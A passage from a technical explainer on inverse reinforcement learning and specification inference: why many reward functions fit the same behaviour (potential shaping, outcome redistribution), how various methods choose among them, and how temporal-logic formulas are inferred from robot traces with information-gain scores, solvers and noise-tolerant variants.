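| s1 to s2 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Wait at s1 | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |
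| s1 back to s0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Wait at s0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Going straight from s0 to s2 earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped reward. The best policy under the shaped reward is still to go to s2 as fast as possible, although someone reading that reward would probably conclude that the robot's goal is to visit s1 and that reaching s2 is a punishment. Waiting at s1 forever earns −0.5 per step, which adds up to −5 after discounting, so entering s2 for −4 is better. Going back and forth to collect the 4.5 repeatedly gains nothing, because each return to s0 earns −5, which discounting reduces to −4.5.

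Suppose the potential Φ is instead 10/9 in s0 and s1, and 0 in s2. Every move, including the last one, now has a reward of −1/9, so the robot is penalised for each step to s2 instead of rewarded for arriving. We cannot tell from any record of its behaviour on this line which of the two rewards it has.

Breaking the rule about terminal states can change which behaviour is best. If Φ were −10 in s2 and still 5 in s1, entering s2 would earn 1 − 9 − 5 = −13, and the robot would do better to wait at s1 forever.

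### Moving reward between outcomes

When the result of an action is uncertain, the reward for each outcome can also change without changing the behaviour, as long as the average reward for the action stays the same. Suppose a robot crossing a wet floor has an 80% chance of crossing cleanly and a 20% chance of skidding. One reward function gives 1 for a clean crossing and 0 for a skid, which averages 0.8. Another gives 0 for a clean crossing and 4 for a skid, which also averages 0.8. An agent that maximises expected return behaves the same under both, although only the second favours skidding.

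Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the state the agent lands in. It covers any change to the reward function that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same. An outcome with zero probability adds nothing to the expected reward, so its reward can be anything. On the three-state line, for instance, the robot cannot jump from s0 to s2, so its behaviour is consistent with any reward for that jump.

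The observer can avoid this ambiguity by considering only rewards that depend on the state and the action, not on the outcome. Crossing the wet floor then has a single reward of 0.8. Because the observer no longer considers separate rewards for the two outcomes, it cannot infer which outcome the robot values.

### What different kinds of behaviour determine

Skalse and colleagues measure ambiguity by grouping together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. This grouping is the *invariance partition* of the data source. With unlimited data, the observer can learn which group the true reward function belongs to, but not which member of the group it is.

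The groups below apply to the three standard behaviour models when the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

| Observed policy | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with every optimal action sometimes taken | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational, with β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
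| Maximum causal entropy, with β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

An optimal policy leaves the observer by far the most freedom in choosing a reward that fits it. The observer can assign any value to each state, then set the rewards so that, for the best actions, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value of the current state. For every other action, this sum can be lower by any amount. The robot's behaviour therefore shows which action is best but not by how much.

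Noisy behaviour can show how much better one action is than another. If a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 goes north 88% of the time and east 12% of the time, the difference in value between the two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, which is about 2. An optimal robot would always go north, whether the difference was 0.01 or 1,000. But even the noisy robot's behaviour reveals only differences between actions in the same state. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Potential shaping shifts the values in this way, so it doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

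These results apply to whole policies, but traces cover only the states the robot visited. Noisy agents try each action some of the time, so in the long run their traces cover every state they can reach. An optimal agent may avoid most of the map. The rewards in the states it avoids are almost unconstrained, except that they cannot make leaving its usual route worthwhile.

Some robots may fit one of these behaviour models better than people do. Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the agent keeps trying every action. If such training succeeds, the maximum-causal-entropy model describes the robot's behaviour exactly. But if the engineers then set the finished robot to always take its most probable action, an observer can no longer tell how close in value the alternatives were.

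### Why soft-optimal behaviour leaves a potential undetermined

Economists reached a version of this result before machine-learning researchers did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved for economic models in 2002 and that Cao and colleagues gave for IRL in 2021. It concerns rewards that depend on the state and action, and *soft-optimal* agents, which is another name for agents that follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

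R₂(s, a) − R₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where E is the average over possible next states. In other words, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left.

The argument uses soft Q-values, which are like ordinary Q-values but also count the future entropy bonuses. With β = 1, it goes like this:

1. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference between their soft Q-values. If two rewards produce the same policy, their soft Q-values can differ only by an amount c(s) that is the same for every action in state s.
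2. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. Adding c(s) to every Q therefore adds c(s) to the soft value.
3. The reward for an action equals its soft Q-value minus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. The two rewards therefore differ by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −c.

The identifiability results originally covered only finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm's joint angles are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the results to continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity doesn't come from dividing a continuous world into discrete pieces.

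### The log-policy reward

One reward in the group is available without any inference. The observer gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

At the junction, north would have a reward of log 0.88, or about −0.13, and east would have log 0.12, or about −2.1. With β = 1, a soft-optimal agent with this reward behaves exactly like the observed robot. The soft value of each state is the logarithm of the sum of its action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore don't affect the agent's choice, and it takes each action with probability exp(log π) = π.

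This works for any policy that gives every action some chance. For example, a robot that picks one of four directions at random would have a reward of log 0.25 for every move, and would count as maximising it. Finding a reward that fits a robot's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the robot has a goal.

If the robot is soft-optimal, the log-policy reward is also a shaped version of the true reward, with the true reward's soft value function as the potential. This shaping moves all the value of future events into the present step, so the log-policy reward looks like a list of habits.

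Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when a standard form of entropy-based IRL can use any reward of this kind, it is equivalent to *behavioural cloning*, which only fits a policy to the recorded actions. To learn more than that, a method has to restrict the rewards it considers.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

For each use of an inferred reward, an invariance partition groups together the rewards that lead to the same result. If all the rewards that fit the data are in the same group, the ambiguity about which one is correct is harmless for that use.

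Finding an optimal policy in the same environment doesn't require identifying the true reward, because every reward that fits an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy leads to the right optimal policy there. This helps explain why IRL can be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The system could recommend good routes on the same road network without finding the true reward behind the travellers' choices.

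Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even ones the agent never followed, because the potential shifts both values by the same amount. They also show that this reward correctly predicts how a soft-optimal agent would behave if some of its actions became unavailable. An engineer could use it to predict what a robot would do with one of its manoeuvres disabled.

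But these guarantees hold only if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. On the three-state line, the original and shaped rewards are equivalent only for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, a planner with the original reward still goes to s2, but one with the shaped reward goes to s1 and stays there, because waiting forever gives a total discounted reward of −1 and entering s2 gives −4.

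Reward functions that produce the same behaviour can also produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the robot that crosses the wet floor has a dry alternative worth 0.7. Crossing earns an average of 0.8 under both reward functions, so the robot crosses. If the floor gets wetter and the chance of a skid rises to 50%, crossing averages 0.5 under the function that rewards a clean crossing and 2 under the one that rewards skidding. The robot would then take the dry route under the first function but still cross the wet floor under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, whatever expected rewards one chooses for the actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. Observing the agent in several environments can reduce the problem.

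Explaining the robot's behaviour leaves much less room for error because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the inferred reward must match the robot's true intentions. The robot's engineers may have deliberately used a shaped reward, since rewards for intermediate steps can speed up training. The training code would then contain the reward of 4.5 for reaching s1, but the fully trained robot's behaviour would not reveal it.

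Other records can narrow the choice of reward function, and a training log and the robot's Q-values together narrow it more than either does alone. A log that lists each run's total reward would rule out moving reward from clean crossings to skids, because runs that skidded would have different totals. It would not reveal the shaping on the three-state line, where runs from s0 earn 0.9 with or without it. The Q-values would reveal the shaping, because the value of moving on from s1 would be −4 instead of 1, but not how the reward for crossing the floor was divided between outcomes.

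### How methods choose one reward

Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule, which favours the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, is a *maximum-margin* method. Such methods need a limit on the size of the rewards, because doubling the rewards would otherwise double the margin. The rule excludes the all-zero reward, which has no margin. It also assumes that the agent had strong reasons for its actions. If a robot always turns north because north is slightly shorter, a maximum-margin method will tend to infer a reward that makes east as bad as the limit allows.

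*Maximum-entropy* methods usually start with a list of features, such as distance travelled and time spent on carpet, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. They adjust the weights until the predicted amount of each feature in the robot's runs matches the observed amount. Most potentials cannot be written as a weighted sum of a few features, so in practice the feature list rules out many of the rewards that would produce the same behaviour. These methods assume that the list includes everything the robot's reward depends on. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the model omits part of the state, the learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs or constraints. For example, if a robot avoids carpet only when its battery is low and the model omits battery level, the method may learn a small penalty for carpet at all times.

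Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, which is enough to identify all the other rewards of a soft-optimal agent with a known noise level. Kang gives the example of a classic study of bus maintenance, in which the model specifies the payoff of replacing an engine in advance. In the three-state line, shaping changes the reward for waiting in state s by 0.9Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −0.1Φ(s). If the observer knows that waiting has a reward of zero, Φ must be zero everywhere, and only the original reward remains. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the rule so that the observer can instead fix the average reward across the actions in each state.

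Another option is to require that the reward depend only on the current state. On the same line, the only shaped version of the original reward that meets this condition gives a penalty of 1/9 for every step before arrival. The robot is then penalised for being elsewhere, instead of being rewarded for arriving as under the other rule. Both rewards reproduce its behaviour perfectly, so only knowledge from outside the recording could justify choosing one of them.

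*Adversarial IRL* often relies on the state-only restriction. It trains a classifier to tell the observed agent's moves from those of a learner, while the learner is trained to make its moves indistinguishable. The classifier's score has one part for the reward and another for the potential, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, perfectly successful training recovers only log π, the log-policy reward again. Separating the true reward from the potential requires four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, the states are connected and covered in a suitable way, and training reaches its exact solution. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. A robot whose wheels slip, for example, violates the condition on transitions.

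Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change during a run, which increases the ambiguity because there is a new potential to choose at every time step. One of their rules picks the reward that changes the fewest times. The algorithm starts at the end of the run and finds the longest final stretch that a single fixed reward can explain. It then repeats the search on what is left, which provably gives the smallest possible number of changes. The rule would suit a robot that delivers parcels until its battery runs low and then heads for a charger. It would mislead an observer if the robot's reward drifted a little at every step. Another rule looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without requiring the observer to list the features first. Their experiments used simulated agents in grid worlds.

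### Keeping every reward that fits

The observer can keep the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward consistent with the behaviour and the behaviour model, instead of choosing one reward. For an optimal agent in a finite world, linear inequalities describe this set, so a computer can search it efficiently. The set always includes useless rewards, such as a constant reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow the set of candidate rewards by observing several imperfect agents that share a reward. The observer states in advance how far each agent's return may fall short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if every agent is within its limit under that reward, so adding an agent can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues then choose the remaining reward that gives the agents the largest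 average advantage over a deliberately poor policy, such as moving at random. This rules out the constant reward, under which all policies score the same.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, each agent knew about only one portal. The researchers calculated the truly optimal policy's return under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell below the highest possible return, so 0 was a perfect score. The average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the agents' shared detours as evidence of their goals.

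This measure shows whether the inferred reward supports the right behaviour, but even a perfect score of 0 doesn't show that it is the true reward, since a constant reward would also score 0. For robots, the method could apply to several software versions that have the same objective but different flaws. The observer would have to set the limits sensibly, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

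*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses how to act in a new environment when one knows only the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set works well only if it happens to be close to the right one. Planning for the worst reward in the set can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the policy that does best on average across the set. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so this only requires planning for the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

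The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies over others because more rewards support them. An observer who starts with this prior already expects certain behaviour before seeing any. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a prior that makes every policy equally likely in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

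With this prior, the centroid for a soft-optimal agent is the log-policy reward, up to rescaling. For an optimal agent that always takes the same action in each state, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other action in the states the agent visited. On the three-state line, if the robot waits at s2 once it arrives, the centroid gives 1 for each move forward from s0 or s1 and 1 for each step of waiting at s2.

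Lazzati and Metelli tried this in simulated grid worlds. In the new world, they reversed the controls, so that the "left" action moved the agent right. The agent that planned with the centroid tended to repeat the observed actions in the states where it had seen them, as far as the new world allowed. That is a reasonable default for imitation when nothing else is known. But if the original agent was trying to reach a particular square, repeating its actions with reversed controls would move the new agent away from that square.

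## Inferring temporal-logic formulas from traces

A per-step reward can't express "do not recharge while wet" unless the state records whether the robot is wet. An engineer who knows the rule can add that bit, but an observer still trying to infer the rule doesn't know which bit to add. Recording the robot's whole history would cover every possible rule, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of moves, and ten moves in four directions already give more than a million.

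A temporal-logic formula can refer to the past directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use two operators for this. "Once φ" is true if φ has held at some step so far. "φ since ψ" is true if φ has held at every step after ψ last held. The rule about wetness is then:

□((charger ∧ once water) → (¬water since dryer))

This means that whenever the robot is at the charger and has ever touched water, it has not touched water since its last visit to the drying tile. Unlike the earlier version with "until", it allows a wet robot to stay away from both the charger and the drying tile.

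### How a learned reward led into lava

Formulas also differ from rewards in how they treat prohibitions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward, and after they removed the charger in the top left corner, the robot following that reward went through lava. They used a discount factor of 0.69 and three features: whether the robot was on lava, whether it was on a charger and whether it was wet.

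A reward function can penalize touching lava, but a robot will still touch it if the alternative is bad enough. Suppose that the robot earns 10 for reaching a charger and loses 2 for touching lava. While a charger is three moves away over safe ground, the robot has no reason to touch lava. If someone removes that charger, the robot might have to choose between a three-move route with lava on the second move and an eight-move route around it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.69, the short route is worth 0.69² × 10 − 0.69 × 2 = 3.4 and the long one is worth 0.69⁷ × 10 = 0.7, so the robot takes the short route.

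With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 7.8 and the long one 9.3, so the robot avoids the lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor can fix the problem. But choosing the right discount factor requires already knowing the right behaviour, which defeats the purpose of learning the task from demonstrations.

The formula ◇charger ∧ □¬lava forbids lava instead of penalizing it, so a robot that satisfies it never crosses lava, wherever the chargers are. But a Boolean specification treats all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad, so it can't directly express "run as fast as possible", for example. If every route to a charger crosses lava, the robot can't satisfy the formula, and the formula doesn't favor crossing one lava tile over crossing ten.

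### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rank the formulas that fit a set of demonstrations by comparing two rates. The *demonstration rate*, p, is the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The *random rate*, q, is the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy the formula. A formula scores well if p is much higher than q.

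The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability p, and assume as little as possible about everything else. This is the principle of maximum entropy. Successful traces then have the same relative probabilities as they would under random actions, and so do failed ones.
2. The probability of a successful trace is therefore its probability under random actions multiplied by p/q. For a failed trace, the multiplier is (1 − p)/(1 − q).
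3. Multiply these probabilities across all n demonstrations. The probabilities under random actions are the same for every formula, so they cancel when the observer compares formulas.
4. Take the logarithm of what remains:

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the *information gain*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The formula "touch lava or never reach the charger" would get the same score as its opposite, since its p and q are just as far apart. To exclude such formulas, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random, and discard any formula whose p is lower than q.

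Suppose five demonstrations all reach the charger without touching lava. Random actions reach the charger 10% of the time and reach it without touching lava 2% of the time. Because p = 1, the information gain is ln(1/q).

| Formula | Random rate | Information gain | Likelihood of the five runs, relative to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true (every trace succeeds) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach the charger | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
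| Reach the charger without touching lava | 0.02 | 3.91 | 50⁵ = 312,500,000 |

Only a fifth of the random runs that reach the charger also avoid lava, so the chance that all five runs would avoid it by luck is 1 in 5⁵, or 1 in 3,125. The runs therefore favor the stricter formula by 3,125 to 1.

The score also tolerates mistakes. If one of the five runs had touched lava, the score would still favor the stricter formula by about 5 to 1, but if two had, it would favor the looser formula by about 22 to 1.

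This reasoning assumes that a robot with no rule about lava would enter it as often as a robot acting at random. But a robot that always takes the shortest route may avoid lava only because the lava isn't on the way. Other coincidences would also raise a formula's score. If all five runs used the east corridor, and random actions reached the charger by that corridor 4% of the time, "reach the charger by the east corridor" would beat "reach the charger" by about 98 to 1. A robot at work, unlike a teacher, has no reason to vary its route to show that the corridor doesn't matter.

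In the extreme case, the formula could list the five demonstrations and count everything else as a failure. Suppose the five runs are all different, each has ten moves, and moves always succeed. Random actions then produce one of the five with probability 5/4¹⁰, or about 1 in 210,000. This formula beats "reach the charger without touching lava" by more than 10¹⁸ to 1, though it is useless for any new run. The hypothesis class must therefore exclude such lists, or a prior must make them extremely improbable.

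### Searching formulas in order of strictness

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but calculating how often random actions would satisfy it is much slower, because this involves counting or sampling the traces those actions could produce. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the number of these calculations by using the fact that some formulas imply others.

Any trace that reaches the charger without touching lava also reaches the charger, so the stricter formula can't have a higher random rate than the looser one. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula scores at least as well, so there is no need to calculate the random rate of the looser one.

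The search starts from "false", which no trace satisfies, and works through looser and looser formulas towards "true". For each formula, it counts how many demonstrations satisfy it. It calculates the random rate only if this count is higher than the count for each of the nearest stricter formulas.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on their grid world. In the scenario, the robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava", and a human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the missing rule about wetness. Each candidate combined the known rule with one extra condition, built from the four tile types and a few operators. This grammar gave 930 candidates and was too simple for any of them to just list whole runs.

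The search took about 95 seconds and calculated 172 random rates, 18% of the number needed to check every candidate. It returned exactly the intended rule. Adding this rule to the known one was easy, because joining two formulas with "and" doesn't require weighing one against the other. But the test was favourable, since the observer already knew two parts of the task and the third was in the hypothesis class. An observer of an unfamiliar robot would usually have to infer all three parts at once, from a much larger class.

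### When the robot can slip

The score has a flaw when actions have uncertain results. It gives the same boost to every successful trace, including one in which the robot drove along the edge of the lava and happened not to slip. This treats the robot as if it had known it wouldn't slip. The score also treats all failures alike, so a robot that struggled towards the charger and slipped at the last moment gets no more credit than one that drove straight into the lava.

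Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct this in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) with the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which an action can depend on the past but not on the future. They give the agent a reward of θ at the end of a run that satisfies the formula, and zero otherwise. They then work backwards from the end, using the soft value from the last section for the agent's choices and the ordinary average over outcomes for random events. Finally, they adjust θ until the predicted success rate matches the rate in the demonstrations.

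Because success can depend on the whole run, this calculation would normally need a tree of every possible history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed structure that merges branches with the same consequences and skips choices that make no difference. For example, once a robot has touched lava, nothing it does later can satisfy □¬lava, so the diagram omits its later choices. The diagram grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, instead of exponentially.

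The method was tested in a grid world where the agent had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping left on each move. The task was to reach a charger within ten steps, avoid lava and not recharge while wet. The six demonstrations were not labeled as successes or failures. One failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table shows the logarithm of how much better each formula explains the six runs than "true" does.

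| Formula | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| true | 0 |
| Recharge, and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The full task was about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up, despite the failed run. "Avoid lava" did much worse than "true", probably because a robot with only that aim would have kept well away from the lava in case it slipped. The earlier score could never give this result, because no formula can score lower than "true" under it.

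In another test, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used a single run in which an agent tried to reach a charger without touching lava, but slipped and failed. The new model rated the intended task more than three times as likely as "true" or either half of the task alone, while the earlier model ranked it last. The new model is therefore suited to inferring what a robot was trying to do from a failed attempt.

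Neither experiment searched a large class of formulas. The main one compared only the eight in the table. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find good candidates and set their priors. They consider priors essential to avoid overfitting, particularly with only one or two demonstrations.

### Counting the steps that break a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had earlier handled failed runs differently, measuring how badly a trace violates a formula instead of checking whether it satisfies the formula. The *violation cost* is the smallest number of steps the observer would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted.

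For □¬lava with γ = 0.9, a run that touches lava only at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.9³, or 0.73. A run that spends steps 0 to 9 on lava and then leaves has a violation cost of 6.5. The method searches for formulas that the observed agent violates much less than a random agent would. It also favors short formulas and returns those with the best trade-offs between length and fit.

Kasenberg and Scheutz compare two ways of calculating the cost. The state-based version uses only the states the agent reached. The action-based version uses the actions the agent chose in each state to calculate the expected cost of continuing to choose that way.

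Their example of the difference is a world with a good state and a bad one. The agent can try to reach the good state, which works 1% of the time, or not try, which never works. A simulated agent with the goal "always be in the good state" tried at every step of three ten-step runs, but only one of the 33 recorded states was the good one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran their search 20 times with each version. The state-based version returned "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy, in 18 searches and the correct formula in the other two. The two formulas are equally long, and their scores were nearly identical because the agent almost never succeeded. The action-based version included the correct formula among its answers every time, since an agent that keeps trying behaves differently from a random one. This is a reason to record a robot's commands as well as its positions.

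The method did less well with a simulated vacuum cleaner, which had to balance cleaning a room against keeping its battery charged. Its actual formula was roughly "at all times, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the searches returned that formula. They all returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", even though the room was never clean in the recorded runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better, because they lead to the same runs. That is reasonable for predicting what the robot will do in the same room, but an engineer would want to know whether the robot was following an instruction to vacuum or to get the room clean, because the two could lead to different behaviour if a second cleaning tool were available.

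The world was deterministic, so the vacuum cleaner's three runs were identical and gave no more information than one. Both simulated agents also minimised violation cost, the quantity the method uses, but a real robot may not. Even with 77 states, each action-based search took about nine hours.

### Building formulas from templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, make the search easier by allowing only three kinds of clause, joined by "and":

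- A condition always holds, such as keeping away from an obstacle.
- The agent eventually completes a subtask, if the situation calls for it.
- The agent doesn't complete one subtask before another, written ¬b U a for "not b until a".

The observer lists the possible conditions and subtasks in advance, and the method infers which clauses apply. Each clause of the first two kinds has a prior probability of 0.8. Shah and colleagues compare three priors for the order of subtasks. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another allows several separate sequences, and the third allows trees, in which one subtask can come before several others that have no fixed order.

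A formula with k clauses has 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, which the method treats as equally likely. Only one combination makes every clause true, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies its likelihood by 2ᵏ. When a demonstration satisfies both a five-clause formula and a three-clause formula, the longer one gains a factor of 4 over the shorter one. After ten such demonstrations, the factor is more than a million. A demonstration that violates the formula makes its likelihood very small. Without the bonus for extra clauses, the method gave too much probability to simple formulas that fit every demonstration but revealed little about the task.

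Unlike the information-gain score, this likelihood doesn't require a model of the environment or its random rates, but it counts every clause as equally surprising. In a world with almost no lava, "avoid lava" would still double the likelihood with every run, even though its information gain would be close to zero.

Shah and colleagues also tested the method on people setting a dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces, while motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The participants had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, put out the pieces the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

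With the prior that allows separate sequences, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the branching prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations included an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. People had placed them in that order in 67 of the demonstrations, but nobody had told them to. An observer could make the same mistake about a robot. If the robot's software always handles objects in alphabetical order, it will place the fork before the spoon every time, and the observer can't learn from any number of ordinary runs that the order doesn't matter.

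A third test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, so the method had labelled failures as well as successes. It then predicted the expert's judgements on exercises it had not seen. The table shows F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) for the prior with separate sequences.

| Objective | Inferred formula | Neural networks |
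|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 |
| Destroy the target in time | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 |

The networks mostly predicted whichever outcome was more common in training, so they were a weak comparison. The formulas also included unnecessary conditions. For the objective about losses, the inferred formula required shooting down 75% of the enemy aircraft and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. Both often accompanied success but were not part of the objective. An observer could spot these extra conditions by reading the formula, but only if they already knew the objective. In this test, the method inferred an expert's standard for success, which may differ from the goal of the software flying the simulated aircraft.

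Kasenberg and Scheutz's method can find formulas that don't fit Shah and colleagues' templates, but it is slower and needs a model of the environment. It also returns a list of formulas without probabilities, while Shah and colleagues' method gives a probability for each formula, so the observer can see how uncertain the answer is. In simulated navigation tests, Shah and colleagues' method took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

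### Finding the smallest formula with a solver

If someone has labelled each trace as a success or a failure, the observer can look for a formula that separates the two groups without assuming anything about how the agent chooses its actions. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey methods that do this. Many of them build on Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, who use a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The method goes like this:

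1. Start with formulas of size 1. The size is the number of different parts in the formula, so ◇dryer has size 2, one for "dryer" and one for the whole.
2. Create true-or-false variables for which symbol goes in each position of the formula and how the positions connect.
3. Create more variables for whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace.
4. Add constraints so that the symbols make a valid formula, the formula is true of every success and it is false of every failure.
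5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, the variables from step 2 give the formula. If it proves that there is none, increase the size by 1 and repeat from step 2.

The first formula found is as small as any that fits. Without the preference for small formulas, the problem would be trivial. The observer could compare each successful trace with each failed one, find the first step at which they differ, and build a formula from these differences. That formula would classify every recorded trace correctly but would probably be useless for new ones, like the formula that lists the demonstrations.

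The smallest formula can still be wrong. Suppose the successful trace is the original run through the grid world, where the robot gets wet, visits the drying tile and recharges. In the failed trace, it goes straight from the water to the charger. The solver would return ◇dryer, because visiting the drying tile separates the two runs. A third run, in which a dry robot succeeds by going straight to the charger, would rule out that formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to ask for labels on runs like this one.

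Larger formulas take much longer to find. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), the leading tool, Scarlet, searches only certain types of formula. Other methods infer automata, which can represent some tasks that LTL cannot.

### Why successful runs alone are not enough

A robot's ordinary log usually has no labelled failures. If every trace is a success, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts any trace. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, therefore look for the strictest formula within a size limit. Without the limit, the strictest formula would accept only the recorded traces. The method returns a formula that fits every recorded trace, and no other fitting formula within the limit is stricter.

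There may be several such formulas. For the original run with a size limit of 2, ◇charger, ◇dryer and ◇water all fit, and none implies another. The method returns only one, and if that is ◇water, an observer could conclude that the robot's goal was to get wet. A larger limit allows ◇charger ∧ ◇dryer ∧ ◇water, which is stricter but no closer to the rule about wetness. Roy and colleagues point out that this is partly unavoidable, since Gold proved in 1967 that no method can be guaranteed to identify formulas of this kind exactly from successes alone, however many there are.

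An observer could make up for the missing failures by using runs the robot could have made but didn't. This is risky, since the robot may have avoided a route only because it was longer. Collecting real failures can be dangerous. Roy and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a failure could mean hitting a pedestrian. A simulator removes the danger, but someone still has to decide which simulated runs count as failures, which requires knowing at least part of the specification.

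### Wrong labels and corrupted traces

The basic solver method has to fit every trace, so it fails if even one label is wrong. Neider and Roy describe a version that uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some constraints but may break others. The solver must still produce a well-formed formula, but it can misclassify some traces, and it keeps their number as low as possible.

This doesn't help if the label is right but the recording is wrong, for example because a faulty sensor missed the drying tile. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this problem by replacing each recorded trace with a group of traces that could have happened. The group contains every trace that differs from the recording in at most k true-or-false readings, where the observer chooses k. The formula must fit at least one trace in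 each group, except for a limited share of the groups. An optimiser chooses the formula and the corrected traces together.

The groups grow quickly as more errors are allowed. The original run has eight states with four readings each (lava, water, dryer and charger), or 32 readings in total. Allowing up to one error gives 33 possible traces, and allowing up to two gives 529.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on traces they generated from known formulas and then corrupted, rather than on observations of a robot or a person. In one set of tests, the rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of the four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the direction of the rule and omits the temperature. In the fourth, it returned a complicated formula that barely resembled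 the rule.

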